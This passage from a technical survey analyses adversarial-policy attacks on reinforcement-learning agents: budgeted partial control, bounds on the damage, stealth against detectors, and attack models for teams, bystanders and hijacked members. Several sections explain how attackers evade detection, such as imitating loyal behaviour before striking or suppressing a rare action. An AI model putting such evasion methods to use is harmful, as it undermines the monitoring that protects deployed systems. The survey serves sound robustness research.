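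Here $a_\alpha$ is the action the attacker wants the other agent to take, and $b$ runs over the actions the benign policy might take instead. In the new game the attacker chooses $a_\alpha$ freely, but it is often replaced by the benign policy's action. Averaging $r^{\mathrm{mix}}_\nu$ over $\pi_\alpha$ gives the same expected reward as averaging the original reward over $\mu$, and the same holds for the transitions. So for every pair of policies, the value of $(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$ in the new game equals the value of $(\pi_\nu, \mu)$ in the original game.

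In the rock-paper-scissors example, the uniform benign opponent adds 0 to the average payoff whatever the victim plays. So the new game is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 0.4 instead of 1, and the loss is again $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.1$.

Because of this rewriting, results about full control also apply to partial control. If the victim is fixed, the attacker faces a single-agent decision process and can train with PPO, as before. The only change to the training code is that, with probability $1-\epsilon$, the simulator discards the attacker's action and draws one from the benign policy. Liu and colleagues also use the rewriting in their convergence proof to apply known properties of zero-sum Markov games.

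For this to work, the benign policy must depend only on the current state. If the other agent's normal behaviour depends on earlier steps, the state must include that history. An attacker who trains in simulation also needs a working copy of the benign policy, which training with full control does not require.

### How much a partial attack can cost

Liu and colleagues bound the damage in terms of the budget. They assume that the victim's reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so its value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The proof measures the difference between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ by their total variation distance,

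$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Since $\mu - \beta = \epsilon(\pi_\alpha - \beta)$, the deployed and benign policies differ by at most $\epsilon$ in every state.

The next step is to track how this changes the states the game passes through. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of the starting state and let $P_\mu$ be the matrix that moves a distribution over states one step forward when the victim meets $\mu$. The discounted share of time spent in each state is

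$$d_\mu = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P_\mu^t\,\rho = (1-\gamma)(I-\gamma P_\mu)^{-1}\rho$$

Write $d_\beta$ and $P_\beta$ for the same quantities without an attack. A standard identity for the difference of two inverse matrices gives

$$d_\mu - d_\beta = (1-\gamma)\,(I-\gamma P_\mu)^{-1}\,\gamma(P_\mu - P_\beta)\,(I-\gamma P_\beta)^{-1}\rho$$

Measure the size of a vector by the sum of its absolute entries. Each inverse matrix enlarges a vector by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and $P_\mu - P_\beta$ by a factor of at most $2\epsilon$. Multiplying these factors gives Liu and colleagues' bound on the shift in states:

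$$\|d_\mu - d_\beta\|_1 \leq \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The victim's value is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its average reward over these states. An attack can lower that average in two ways, by changing the rewards within each state (at most $2\epsilon$ in their accounting) and by steering the game into worse states (at most the shift above). Together,

$$|V(\pi_\nu,\beta) - V(\pi_\nu,\mu)| \leq \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(2\epsilon + \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right) = \frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

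This bound is informative only for very small budgets. No attack can reduce the victim's value by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, the whole range of possible values, and the bound reaches that figure at $\epsilon = (1-\gamma)/2$. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Gleave and colleagues used, that budget is 0.005, or one attacked step in 200. The smallest budget in Liu and colleagues' wrestling experiments is 0.2, forty times as large. The bound would be informative at that budget only if $\gamma$ were below 0.6, and rewards more than a few steps ahead would then add little to the victim's return.

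### A tighter bound by coupling

Part of this weakness comes from the proof. The following argument is not in Liu and colleagues' paper. It uses coupling, a technique that *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) applies to a similar comparison between two policies.

We run two copies of the game with the same random numbers, one with the benign opponent and one under attack. At each step, we toss the attack coin. If it comes up benign, both opponents take the same action, so the two games stay identical until the coin first comes up for the attacker. After that they may differ completely, but their rewards at any one step can't differ by more than 1.

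The coin has come up for the attacker at least once by step $t$, counting from 0, with probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^{t+1}$. Adding up the largest possible difference at each step gives

$$|V(\pi_\nu,\beta) - V(\pi_\nu,\mu)| \leq \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^{t+1}\big] = \frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\epsilon)}$$

This figure stays below $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every budget below 1.

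| $\gamma$ | $\epsilon$ | Largest possible loss | Liu and colleagues' bound | Coupling bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 40 | 7.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 20 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 100 | 100 | 33.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 100 | 4,000 | 96.2 |

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves a general result that gives the same formula. It compares one policy's value in two environments whose expected rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$ and whose transition probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon_T$, summed over next states. The victim is in two such environments when it faces $\beta$ and when it faces $\mu$, with $\epsilon_R = \epsilon$ and $\epsilon_T = 2\epsilon$. The older linear version of the lemma already gives $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, half of Liu and colleagues' bound. It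 is still loose because it adds a new error of the same size at every step, until the summed errors exceed a probability of 1. The coupling argument avoids this because it counts each pair of games as separating at most once.

Lobel and Parr show with a two-state example that nobody can improve their bound without further assumptions. The example translates directly into an attack. A robot walks along a ledge and earns 1 at every step. Its benign companion never pushes it. A push cancels that step's reward and knocks the robot off, after which it earns nothing. An attacker who always pushes when in control leaves the robot with

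$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(1-\epsilon)^{t+1} = \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ this is 4.7 instead of 10, and the loss of 5.3 exactly equals the coupling bound. So a better guarantee has to use a fact about the particular game, such as the robot's ability to climb back. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) draws a similar lesson for agents trained on imperfect simulators, citing Lobel and Parr as a reason to improve the training objective instead of the analysis.

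The ledge also tests how Liu and colleagues interpret their bound. They take it to mean that an attacker needs a sufficiently large budget to do serious damage, whereas a tiny change to an image can cause a classifier to make a large error. They add that long games give the attacker more scope. The budget the attacker needs depends almost entirely on the length of the game. At $\gamma = 0.99$, controlling one step in 200 can reduce the victim's value by a third, and controlling one in 100 can reduce it by half. A budget is small only if the attacker is unlikely to get a turn within the victim's effective horizon.

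### Why a small budget is not the same as a small deviation

Liu and colleagues prove their bounds for any deployed policy within total variation distance $\epsilon$ of the benign one. This condition covers every mixture with budget $\epsilon$, as well as many policies that are not mixtures.

Suppose the benign policy chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5 and the budget is $\epsilon = 0.2$. An attacker who always picks the first action raises its probability to $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6$, while the total variation limit would allow 0.7. The mixture achieves less because the benign policy would have chosen the first action half the time anyway. More generally, a mixture must leave every action with at least $1-\epsilon$ times its benign probability, while a policy limited only by total variation distance can take the whole reduction from one action.

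The difference affects how much harm an attacker can do. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform benign policy and $\epsilon = 0.4$, the lopsided victim loses 0.1 per round against the worst mixture. It loses about 0.18 against the worst policy within distance 0.4, which never plays scissors and plays paper about 73 per cent of the time. On the ledge, the two limits allow the same damage, because the benign companion never pushes and so never chooses the same action as the attacker.

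The budget model is especially poor at describing attacks that work by omitting an action. Suppose a benign driver brakes with probability 0.05 in some traffic situation. A driver who never brakes there is within total variation distance 0.05 of the benign one, but a mixture with a budget of 0.05 still brakes with probability at least 0.0475, and no budget below 1 reduces this to zero. This is appropriate if the attacker really does lose control most of the time, but less suitable for an attacker with full control who wants to look normal and might do so by suppressing one rare but important action. A defence that protects against every mixture with budget $\epsilon$ therefore doesn't necessarily protect against every policy within total variation distance $\epsilon$ of the benign one. An attacker with full control could also behave normally for most of the game and deviate only at critical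 moments, instead of spreading the deviation evenly over every step as the coin does.

### What would give an attack away

Liu and colleagues object that the full-control attack is easy to spot, because a single still image of an opponent flailing on the ground is enough to reveal it. They propose the budget as a way to make attacks stealthier, with the attacker adjusting it to trade some success for behaviour that looks more normal.

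Their bound on $\|d_\mu - d_\beta\|_1$ concerns what an observer would see in still images. If someone takes a frame at random from a game, with later frames less likely because of the discount, then $d_\mu$ is the distribution of the state it shows. The distance between two distributions in this measure never exceeds 2, so the bound $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ becomes empty at $\epsilon = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, about 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The coupling argument improves it to

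$$\|d_\mu - d_\beta\|_1 \leq \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma+\gamma\epsilon}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, this is 1.90. If the distance is that large and attacked and normal games are equally common, an observer who knows both distributions can classify a single frame correctly about 98 per cent of the time. So a budget of 0.2 doesn't by itself guarantee that frames from a long game look normal.

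A second bound concerns $P_\nu^{\mu}(s'\mid s,a_\nu)$, the averaged transition function that the victim experiences. Liu and colleagues prove that

$$D_f\big(P_\nu^{\mu}(\cdot\mid s,a_\nu),\ P_\nu^{\beta}(\cdot\mid s,a_\nu)\big) \leq D_f\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s),\ \beta(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

for any measure $D_f$ from a large family, the $f$-divergences, which includes total variation. The environment turns the opponent's action into a next state, possibly with some noise, and no such processing can make two distributions easier to tell apart. In total variation the right-hand side is at most $\epsilon$. There is no discount factor in this bound, so it remains informative in long games. It covers only a single step, though, and a detector can add up evidence over many.

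### Stealth in single-agent attacks

Two earlier papers take this accumulation of evidence into account. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, study an attacker who secretly replaces the victim's chosen action. They argue that limiting the size of the change does not make an attack stealthy, because a victim who knows the environment's dynamics can check whether each new state is a plausible result of the action it chose. Their measure of detectability is an information rate $I$: the average, over the states visited under attack, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

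$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

with the attacked transition probabilities as $p$ and the normal ones as $q$. If the victim is willing to accept one false alarm every $\bar T$ steps on average, even the best detector needs roughly $\ln(\bar T)/I$ steps to notice the attack, when $\bar T$ is large.

For example, suppose an opponent normally chooses between two actions equally often, and a mixture shifts the probabilities to (0.6, 0.4). The KL divergence is about 0.020 per step. An observer who sees the actions directly and accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps would need about 460 steps to detect the change. Detection takes longer if the environment blurs the effect of the actions.

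Russo and Proutiere tested this idea on an inventory problem, in which the victim manages stock under uncertain demand. They used two standard detectors: CUSUM, which adds up evidence for a known attack, and a generalised likelihood ratio test, which can be used when the attack isn't known in advance. An attack that limited the information rate took roughly three times as long to detect as one that limited the size of the change, though the victim's loss was similar.

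*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar limit to false observations. The attacker must keep the KL divergence between the normal and attacked distributions of the victim's whole history below a threshold. In a one-step example, the true state is the first of two with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the victim's return from 1 to 0, but also reverses how often the victim sees each state. A stealthier attacker always lies about the first state and lies about the second half the time. The victim then sees each state exactly as often as before, but its return is only 1/6. Franzmeyer and colleagues found their attacks significantly harder to detect than existing ones, for automated detectors and for people in a small study.

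An adversarial policy can't be both completely invisible and harmful if the victim sees the whole state and its reward depends only on that state and its own action. If every transition the victim experiences has its normal probability, then so does every sequence of states and actions, and the victim's expected return is unchanged. The attack on observations can be both because what the victim sees can differ from what is actually happening.

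An adversarial policy leaves $P$ unchanged, so a victim cannot detect it by checking only the physics. The victim would have to know how the other agent normally behaves, and then rule out that this agent has changed its behaviour for some other reason.

Liu and colleagues argue that their bound on transitions ensures low detectability as both papers define it. This is too strong for Russo and Proutiere's measure, the KL divergence of the attacked distribution from the normal one. A small total variation distance does not limit this divergence, which is infinite if the attacker ever does something the benign policy never does. On the ledge, one push reveals the attack, however small the budget. Franzmeyer and colleagues put the two distributions in the opposite order, and then a small budget does limit the divergence. Because $\mu$ is never less than $(1-\epsilon)\beta$, the divergence is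 at most $-\ln(1-\epsilon)$ per step, about 0.22 at $\epsilon = 0.2$. Over a 100-step game this allows a total of 22, which is far from undetectable.

### The RoboSumo measurements

Since the bounds are loose at realistic budgets, the case for stealth depends on experiments. Liu and colleagues used RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling game for robots with several legs. The robots were modelled on ants, bugs and spiders, and each fought another of the same type.

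In the main comparison, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 had the same success rate as one with full control. Liu and colleagues selected the most important features of the victim's observations by how much they vary, then plotted their distributions under each attack. The low-budget attacker shifted these distributions much less. However, this selection may leave out some of the features most useful for detection, since a feature that is almost constant in normal play could be an excellent warning sign if it suddenly changed.

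Matching the success rates makes the comparison fairer but probably means the full-control attacker wasn't the strongest available. In a separate test against an undefended victim, the attacker scored 0.59 with a budget of 0.3, 0.78 with a budget of 0.7 and 0.90 with full control, where a win appears to count as 1 and a tie as a half. The matched comparison is therefore good evidence that a moderately successful attack can look more normal if it uses a small budget, but not that an attacker can look normal while keeping a score of 0.90.

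Liu and colleagues also measured the shift with the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest average squared distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation, this takes into account how far a joint has moved. The distance was smaller for budgets of 0.7 and 0.3 than for full control in all three kinds of match, and KL divergence and Hellinger distance also favoured the smaller budgets. But Liu and colleagues do not report matching the success rates here, so part of the reduction may reflect weaker attacks.

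Their lists of the ten most important features in each kind of match give a less clear picture. One can compare the lists by counting how many of the top ten features in normal play are also in the top ten under attack.

| Match | Features shared with normal play, limited attack | Features shared with normal play, full control |
|---|---|---|
| Spider against spider | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ant against ant | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
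| Bug against bug | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The limited attack looks more normal only for the bugs, which suggests that the size of the benefit depends on the robot. This measure is crude, however, because a feature can stay on the list while its values change a lot.

Liu and colleagues published animations in which low-budget attackers look more like normal opponents, but they report no study with human observers. They also did not run a detector on any of these attacks, such as CUSUM, a likelihood ratio test, a trained anomaly detector or the model of the victim's activations that Gleave and colleagues used. CUSUM and a likelihood ratio test could pick up irregularities in the order of events, which a comparison of states ignores. For example, a robot walking backwards can pass through the same positions as one walking forwards. Liu and colleagues note that actions and rewards are often private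 in systems with many agents, so a detector may not have access to them. In RoboSumo, however, the victim observes its opponent's joint positions at every step, and a detector could use the changes between steps to infer much of what the opponent is doing.

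## Attack models for teams, bystanders and limited observation

In the attacks described so far, one attacker controls one opponent and sees about as much as a normal player would. A drone swarm or a power grid contains many agents, and an attacker there may control several of them or see only what is nearby. Researchers have written a separate attack model for many such situations, but five questions are enough to describe each one:

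1. Which agents does the attacker control?
2. What do those agents observe while they act?
3. What does the attacker know about the victim?
4. What does the attacker optimise?
5. What limits the attack?

Let $K$ be the set of agents the attacker controls, $\pi_K$ their joint policy and $\pi_{-K}$ the fixed policies of everyone else. The attacker looks for

$$\min_{\pi_K \in \Pi} J(\pi_K, \pi_{-K})$$

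where $J$ is whatever the attacker wants to lower and $\Pi$ is the set of policies the model allows. The agents' observations are the inputs of $\pi_K$, and the attacker's knowledge of the victim determines how it can search for a solution. For Gleave and colleagues, $K$ is a single opponent and $\Pi$ contains every policy, while Liu and colleagues shrink $\Pi$ to mixtures with the benign policy.

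The attacker can treat every fixed policy as part of the environment, however many agents there are. If one program sees everything and controls every agent in $K$, the attacker has an ordinary single-agent problem with a larger set of actions. If each agent in $K$ must choose actions using only its own history of observations, the problem is a Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process), in which the agents share a reward. Dec-POMDPs are much harder to solve, so a failed attack is even weaker evidence that the victim is robust.

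### Attackers who see only part of the game

*SUB-PLAY* considers contests between two teams in which the victims see the full state but the attackers see only part of it. A faulty sensor or an obstacle may hide a victim at random, or a victim may be out of range or in a region the attackers can't see into. The attackers know the number of victims, $N$, but nothing about their policies.

The method trains $N+1$ subpolicies, one for each number of victims an attacker can currently see, from 0 to $N$. During play, each attacker counts the victims in view and switches to the matching subpolicy.

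Some cases come up too rarely to train on. If each of three victims is visible with probability 0.75, independently of the others, an attacker sees all three 42 per cent of the time and none of them 1.6 per cent of the time. The method therefore copies experience between cases. A step recorded with $j$ victims in view also enters the training data for case $k$ with probability

$$(\lambda - f_k + \sigma)^{|j-k|/\sqrt{N+1}}$$

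capped at 1. Here $f_k$ is the share of steps that belong to case $k$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of these shares, and $\lambda$ is a constant, 0.5 in the experiments. (A different rule applies if $f_k$ exceeds $\lambda$.) In the example, the case with no victim in view receives 81 per cent of the steps recorded with one victim in view and 54 per cent of those recorded with three.

Using a separate subpolicy for each case changes how the attacker trains but not what it can do. Every observation belongs to exactly one case, so the subpolicies together form one ordinary policy, which a single large network could also represent.

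The tests used two simple pursuit games in which the victims are predators that try to touch faster prey, and the attacker controls the prey. In the baseline, the prey moves at a fixed speed in a fixed direction and picks a new course after a collision. The predators' performance was measured by combining how often they caught the prey and how often they touched it. The attack cut this measure to 52 per cent of the baseline level when sightings failed at random, 56 per cent with limited range and 59 per cent with a hidden region. These reductions were 32, 27 and 50 per cent larger than those from Gleave and colleagues' method, which trains one policy for all situations.

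These figures are weak evidence of a flaw in the predators. The attack still worked when the prey could not see the predators. The prey usually ran to the edge of the map at top speed and waited there, which would probably work against any slower pursuer, and the baseline prey never tries it. The trained attackers were also not best responses. Some did better with a quarter of their sightings masked than with a full view, even though an attacker with a full view could do at least as well by ignoring some of what it sees.

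### Bystanders

Some attackers cannot compete against the victim directly. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* lets the attacker control bystanders, such as other cars on a motorway or neutral units on a StarCraft II map, which neither compete nor cooperate with the victims. The Markov game stays the same, because a bystander's action affects the next state as any other agent's does. But the attacker does not see the victims' rewards, observations or actions, or the full state during play. It learns how the victims fared only when an episode ends.

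Since $-r_\nu$ is not available, the attacker builds a reward from "failure paths", meaning ways in which the victims' task can go wrong. The paper uses damage to the victims and delay to their task, added together with hand-chosen weights. Without the full state the attacker can't measure even these step by step, so it trains a recurrent network $M$ to estimate each step's reward from the bystanders' own observations $o_t$. After an episode with outcome $R$, which is zero if the victims succeeded and large if they failed, training adjusts the network to reduce

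$$\Big(R - \sum_t M(o_t)\Big)^2$$

The outcome fixes only the sum of the estimates. If $R$ is 10, the network may assign all 10 to the last step or spread it over the whole episode. If the sum is right for every episode and there is no discounting, both ways of dividing the reward rank the attacker's policies in the same order and differ only in how easy they are to learn from. On a StarCraft map with eight soldiers on each side, the attack converged after 2 million episodes with this network and 18 million with a conventional reward.

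| Task | Victims' win rate, no attack | Victims' win rate, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway driving | 100% | 12% |
| Driving through an intersection | 72% | 28% |

The driving results are hard to interpret. Three hostile cars share the motorway with three victims, and a hostile car that brakes hard enough in front of a victim can cause a crash whatever policy the victim follows. A masking test like Gleave and colleagues' would help distinguish this kind of obstruction from a weakness in the victims' policies.

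### A hijacked member of a cooperative team

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jieyu Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attack on cooperative teams that falsifies what one member observes. The other members see a teammate behaving badly, and an attacker who controls that teammate's actions can produce the same effect directly.

The 2023 paper on adversarial minority influence describes an attacker that controls one team member and does not know the parameters of the others. The attacker's reward depends on how strongly its actions change what the others do. This is measured with a quantity derived from mutual information that leaves out the others' influence on the attacker. Changing a teammate's action does not necessarily harm the team, so a separate reinforcement-learning agent learns which actions by the victims would be most harmful to the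 team, and the attacker tries to steer them towards those. The attack worked in StarCraft II, on simulated robots with many joints, and on a swarm of real robots.

Both models name the compromised member in advance. The rest of a real team may not know which member it is, or whether there is one. Distributed computing calls this a Byzantine failure: a component behaves arbitrarily and the others do not know which. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, build a model of attack and defence around this uncertainty. (Simin Li, the first author, also led the two later studies below.)

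Each agent $i$ draws a hidden type $\theta^i$ at random at the start of an episode, 0 for loyal or 1 for hostile, and keeps it until the episode ends. A loyal agent follows its policy $\pi^i$, which depends on its own history $H^i$ of observations and actions. An adversarial policy $\hat\pi^i$, which has access to every agent's type, replaces a hostile agent's actions. Li and colleagues assume at most one hostile agent per episode. In training, half of the episodes have no hostile agent, and in the rest each agent is equally likely to be the hostile one.

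This is a Bayesian game, John Harsanyi's 1967 model of players who lack information about each other. A loyal agent can prepare for hidden types by choosing a policy that does well on average over the prior probabilities $p(\theta)$. Li and colleagues call this *ex ante* robustness:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(\pi, \hat\pi)\Big]$$

The aim is *ex interim* robustness, which replaces the prior with the belief $p(\theta \mid H)$ that the agent holds after watching its teammates, and lets the policy depend on that belief.

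For example, two agents each call heads or tails and share a reward of 1 if they match. A loyal partner always calls heads, a hostile partner wants a mismatch, and the two types are equally likely. If an agent calls heads with probability $q \geq 1/2$, it matches a loyal partner with probability $q$. A hostile partner calls tails, so the agent matches it with probability $1-q$. The average reward is therefore 1/2 for every such $q$. An agent that knew its partner's type would always call heads with a loyal partner and toss a fair coin with a hostile one, for an average of 3/4.

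An agent has to gain that knowledge by observing behaviour. Suppose it assigns probability 1/8 to a teammate being hostile, and that loyal teammates make a particular unhelpful move 10 per cent of the time and hostile ones 70 per cent. By Bayes' rule, seeing the move once raises the probability to 1/2, and seeing it twice raises the probability to 7/8. A deployed agent cannot do this calculation because it doesn't know the other agents' policies, so Li and colleagues train a recurrent network to estimate which teammates are hostile from the agent's history.

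### What the Byzantine model guarantees

The solution is a "robust Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium", in which each loyal agent does as well as possible given its beliefs, the beliefs follow Bayes' rule, and the adversarial policy is the worst one for each combination of types. Li and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if the sets of agents, states, observations and actions are finite, the set of types is compact and the policies are stationary. The policies may have to randomise, as in the coin toss above.

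They also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* one, whatever the agents' types. The proof relies on beliefs converging to the true types, which requires a hostile agent to reveal itself through its behaviour. An attacker can stay hidden by imitating a loyal teammate for 50 steps before it strikes, and the theorem does not bound the damage it does before the other agents identify it.

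One of the two convergence results is that, if the number of states, actions and possible beliefs is finite, value estimates approach a single answer under repeated updates, because each update shrinks the distance between any two estimates to at most $\gamma$ times what it was.

The other covers the policies. The loyal agents and the attacker both learn by following gradients of the value, and the attacker learns faster. With probability 1, they converge to an *ex interim* equilibrium if the step sizes $\alpha_n$ (loyal) and $\beta_n$ (hostile) satisfy

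$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \sum_n \beta_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n (\alpha_n^2 + \beta_n^2) < \infty, \qquad \frac{\alpha_n}{\beta_n} \to 0$$

leaving out constants for how often each type occurs. For example, $\alpha_n = 1/n$ and $\beta_n = 1/n^{0.6}$ qualify. Training must also visit every combination of state, action and type infinitely often, the value function must be Lipschitz continuous, the random errors must average out, and the policies must stay bounded.

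The remaining assumption, that a "global asymptotically stable" equilibrium exists, is the most demanding. Roughly, it means that an idealised version of the learning process reaches the equilibrium from any starting point, which is close to what one would want the theorem to prove. The theorem also gives no bound on speed, whereas Liu and colleagues bound the number of training steps. Li and colleagues describe finite-sample, global guarantees without restrictive assumptions as an open problem.

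Their experiments also fall outside the theorem, which requires learning rates whose squares have a finite sum and a ratio of the loyal agents' rate to the attacker's that shrinks to zero. A faster learning rate for the attacker made training unstable in one game, so they gave both sides the same fixed rate and updated the loyal agents once for every five or ten attacker updates. The squares of a fixed rate add up to infinity and the update ratio stays constant, so neither condition holds, although they argue that the proof still applies.

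The trained teams still performed well. Li and colleagues tested them in a 100-round matching game, a grid world where agents gather food together, and a StarCraft battle of four soldiers against three, training a new attacker against each team member in turn. In all three, the belief-based teams came close to the highest reward attainable under attack and matched a version that was told the true types. Averaged over several kinds of attack, their reward was about 6 per cent higher than that of other methods in the two simpler games and 25 per cent higher in StarCraft.

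The design of these tests partly addresses the objection that a hijacked team may fail only because it has lost a member's help. The hijacked soldier cannot shoot its allies, and the three loyal soldiers can still beat their three enemies. One conventionally trained team lost because the hijacked soldier walked away from the fight and two loyal soldiers followed it, leaving the last to face three opponents alone. In the grid world, Li and colleagues turned off collisions so that the attacker could not block the way.

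### Choosing which agents to compromise

With a thousand agents, an attacker who can compromise a hundred has about $10^{139}$ groups to choose from. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make this choice part of the attack:

$$\min_{K:\ |K| = k}\ \min_{\pi_K}\ J(\pi_K, \pi_{-K})$$

Each compromised agent $i$ has its own attack budget $\epsilon^i$, as in Liu and colleagues' model. Li and colleagues prove that choosing which agents to compromise is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Training a new attacker for each candidate group would also take far too long.

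They instead estimate the damage from recordings of the team working normally. Their formula takes agent $i$'s ordinary value and subtracts a penalty at each step:

$$(\epsilon^i + \xi + \epsilon^i \xi)\,\|Q^i\|_q$$

Here $\xi$ is the average budget over all agents, and $\|Q^i\|_q$ is the $q$-norm of the action values $Q^i$. The three terms account for the agent's own corruption, the corruption of the other agents, and the interaction between the two. A greedy version of the method adds agents one at a time, always picking the one that lowers the team's average estimate the most, until it has chosen $k$ agents. Another version uses reinforcement learning to learn the sequence of choices.

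The penalty cannot be exact for real policies, although Li and colleagues describe it as exact and rely on this to prove that the method preserves the best choice of agents. If every action is worth 10, no change of policy does harm, yet the formula still subtracts a penalty. The estimates are still useful in practice. Their correlation with the results of attacks that Li and colleagues trained was 0.97 in a simulated battle and 0.91 in a taxi-dispatch task.

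The better of the two versions beat all five rival methods in 17 of 18 tasks with 50 to 400 agents. In the battle with 144 agents, a team with 18 hijacked members scored 731 on average when those members were chosen at random and 505 when the method chose them. With 8 of 64 agents hijacked, the scores were 298 and 282, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. The most damaging agents to hijack were those nearest the enemy in the battle and those near the busy centre of the map in the taxi task.

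### Whether robustness carries over between attack models

A team that withstands one of these attacks may not withstand another. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this on 18 tasks in which teams control robot hands, groups of quadrotors, traffic lights or the voltage of a power grid. They used 34 settings of three standard algorithms and their hyperparameters, and trained each setting with five random seeds on every task. This produced 3,060 teams, and they ran 27 tests on each, or 82,620 in total.

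One of the 27 tests had no disturbance. Thirteen measured robustness, meaning performance during a disturbance, and the other 13 measured resilience, meaning performance after the disturbance had stopped. Six disturbances affected observations, six affected actions and one changed the environment. The action disturbances were random, greedy or fully trained adversarial policies, each with a budget of 0.1 over every agent or 0.2 over a single agent.

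Teams that cooperated better were also more robust to mild disturbances, but this link weakened steadily as the disturbances grew. Robustness to disturbances of all agents poorly predicted robustness to an attack on one agent. Similarly, robustness to disturbances of observations, actions or the environment poorly predicted robustness to disturbances of the other two. Li and colleagues call these kinds of robustness "uncorrelated", but their statistical tests support only the weaker claim that correlations are lower between kinds than within them. The p-values are probably also too small, because the correlations all come from the same 13 disturbances and are not independent.

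The finding conflicts with part of the Byzantine paper, which reported that the belief-based defence also worked against false observations. The 2025 study cites that defence as an example of one that remains vulnerable to them. Developers should therefore test a defence against every relevant attack model instead of inferring one result from another.

On average, choosing the best hyperparameters for each task raised cooperation by 53 per cent, robustness by 35 per cent and resilience by 60 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same measures they report. Still, when a new defence beats a poorly tuned baseline, tuning the baseline may have brought the same gains.

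### Attacks on the victim's interaction with the environment

McMahan and colleagues' framework for state, observation, action and reward attacks partly applies to adversarial policies. They too treat a fixed victim as part of the environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary decision process, which they call a meta-MDP. They prove that an attacker can solve this process in polynomial time if it knows the environment, and otherwise can learn a solution from a polynomial number of samples.

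Their attacker chooses from lists of permitted changes rather than from another agent's actions. It also takes turns with the victim, whereas an adversarial policy acts at the same time. In rock-paper-scissors, an attacker who moves after seeing the victim's choice wins every round, even against the uniform policy, which no simultaneous opponent can exploit.

The difference also matters for defence. McMahan and colleagues model defence as a turn-based game in which the victim may not see the true state, and show that finding the best defence is NP-hard in general but tractable in many special cases. Neither the hardness result nor their efficient algorithms automatically apply to a victim who sees the true state and faces a hostile opponent.

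### What none of these models covers

All of these models treat the attackers as a single player with one objective. If two traders each wanted a rival's trading agent to lose money to them alone, they would compete and might undo each other's work. Their game may have several equilibria, and the result would depend on which one they reached. A guarantee against a coalition that controls both traders would still cover this case, because the coalition could do anything the traders can do separately, but the guarantee might be far too pessimistic.

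The models also assume that the set of compromised agents stays fixed during an episode, which rules out malware that spreads from one robot to the next, or an attacker who waits to see which agent becomes important. They do not cover victims that keep learning during the attack. None of them covers an attacker who hijacks one agent and falsifies another's observations at the same time, although someone who has broken into a swarm's network could plausibly do both.

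| Model | Agents controlled | What they observe | Knowledge of the victim | Objective | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | One opponent | What a normal opponent sees | Can play against it | Win the game | None |
| Liu and colleagues | One other agent, part of the time | The state | Can play against it | Lower the victim's reward | Attack budget |
| *SUB-PLAY* | A whole opposing team | Part of the state | Team size; can play against it | Win the contest | Restricted view |
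| Neutral agents | One or more bystanders | Part of the state | Outcome of each episode | Weighted failure paths | No part in the contest |
| Adversarial minority influence | One team member | Its own observations | No access to parameters | Steer teammates into harmful actions | One member |
| Li and colleagues, hidden types | At most one team member | Its own history and all types | Can train against the fixed team | Lower the team's reward | Types fixed for the episode |
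| Li and colleagues, choice of agents | $k$ of $N$ team members | Own state and population averages | Recordings of normal play | Lower the team's reward | $k$ and a budget per agent |
| McMahan and colleagues | None | The victim's interaction with the environment | Can plan or learn against it | The attacker's own reward | Permitted changes |

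## Why retraining against known attackers does not give a guarantee

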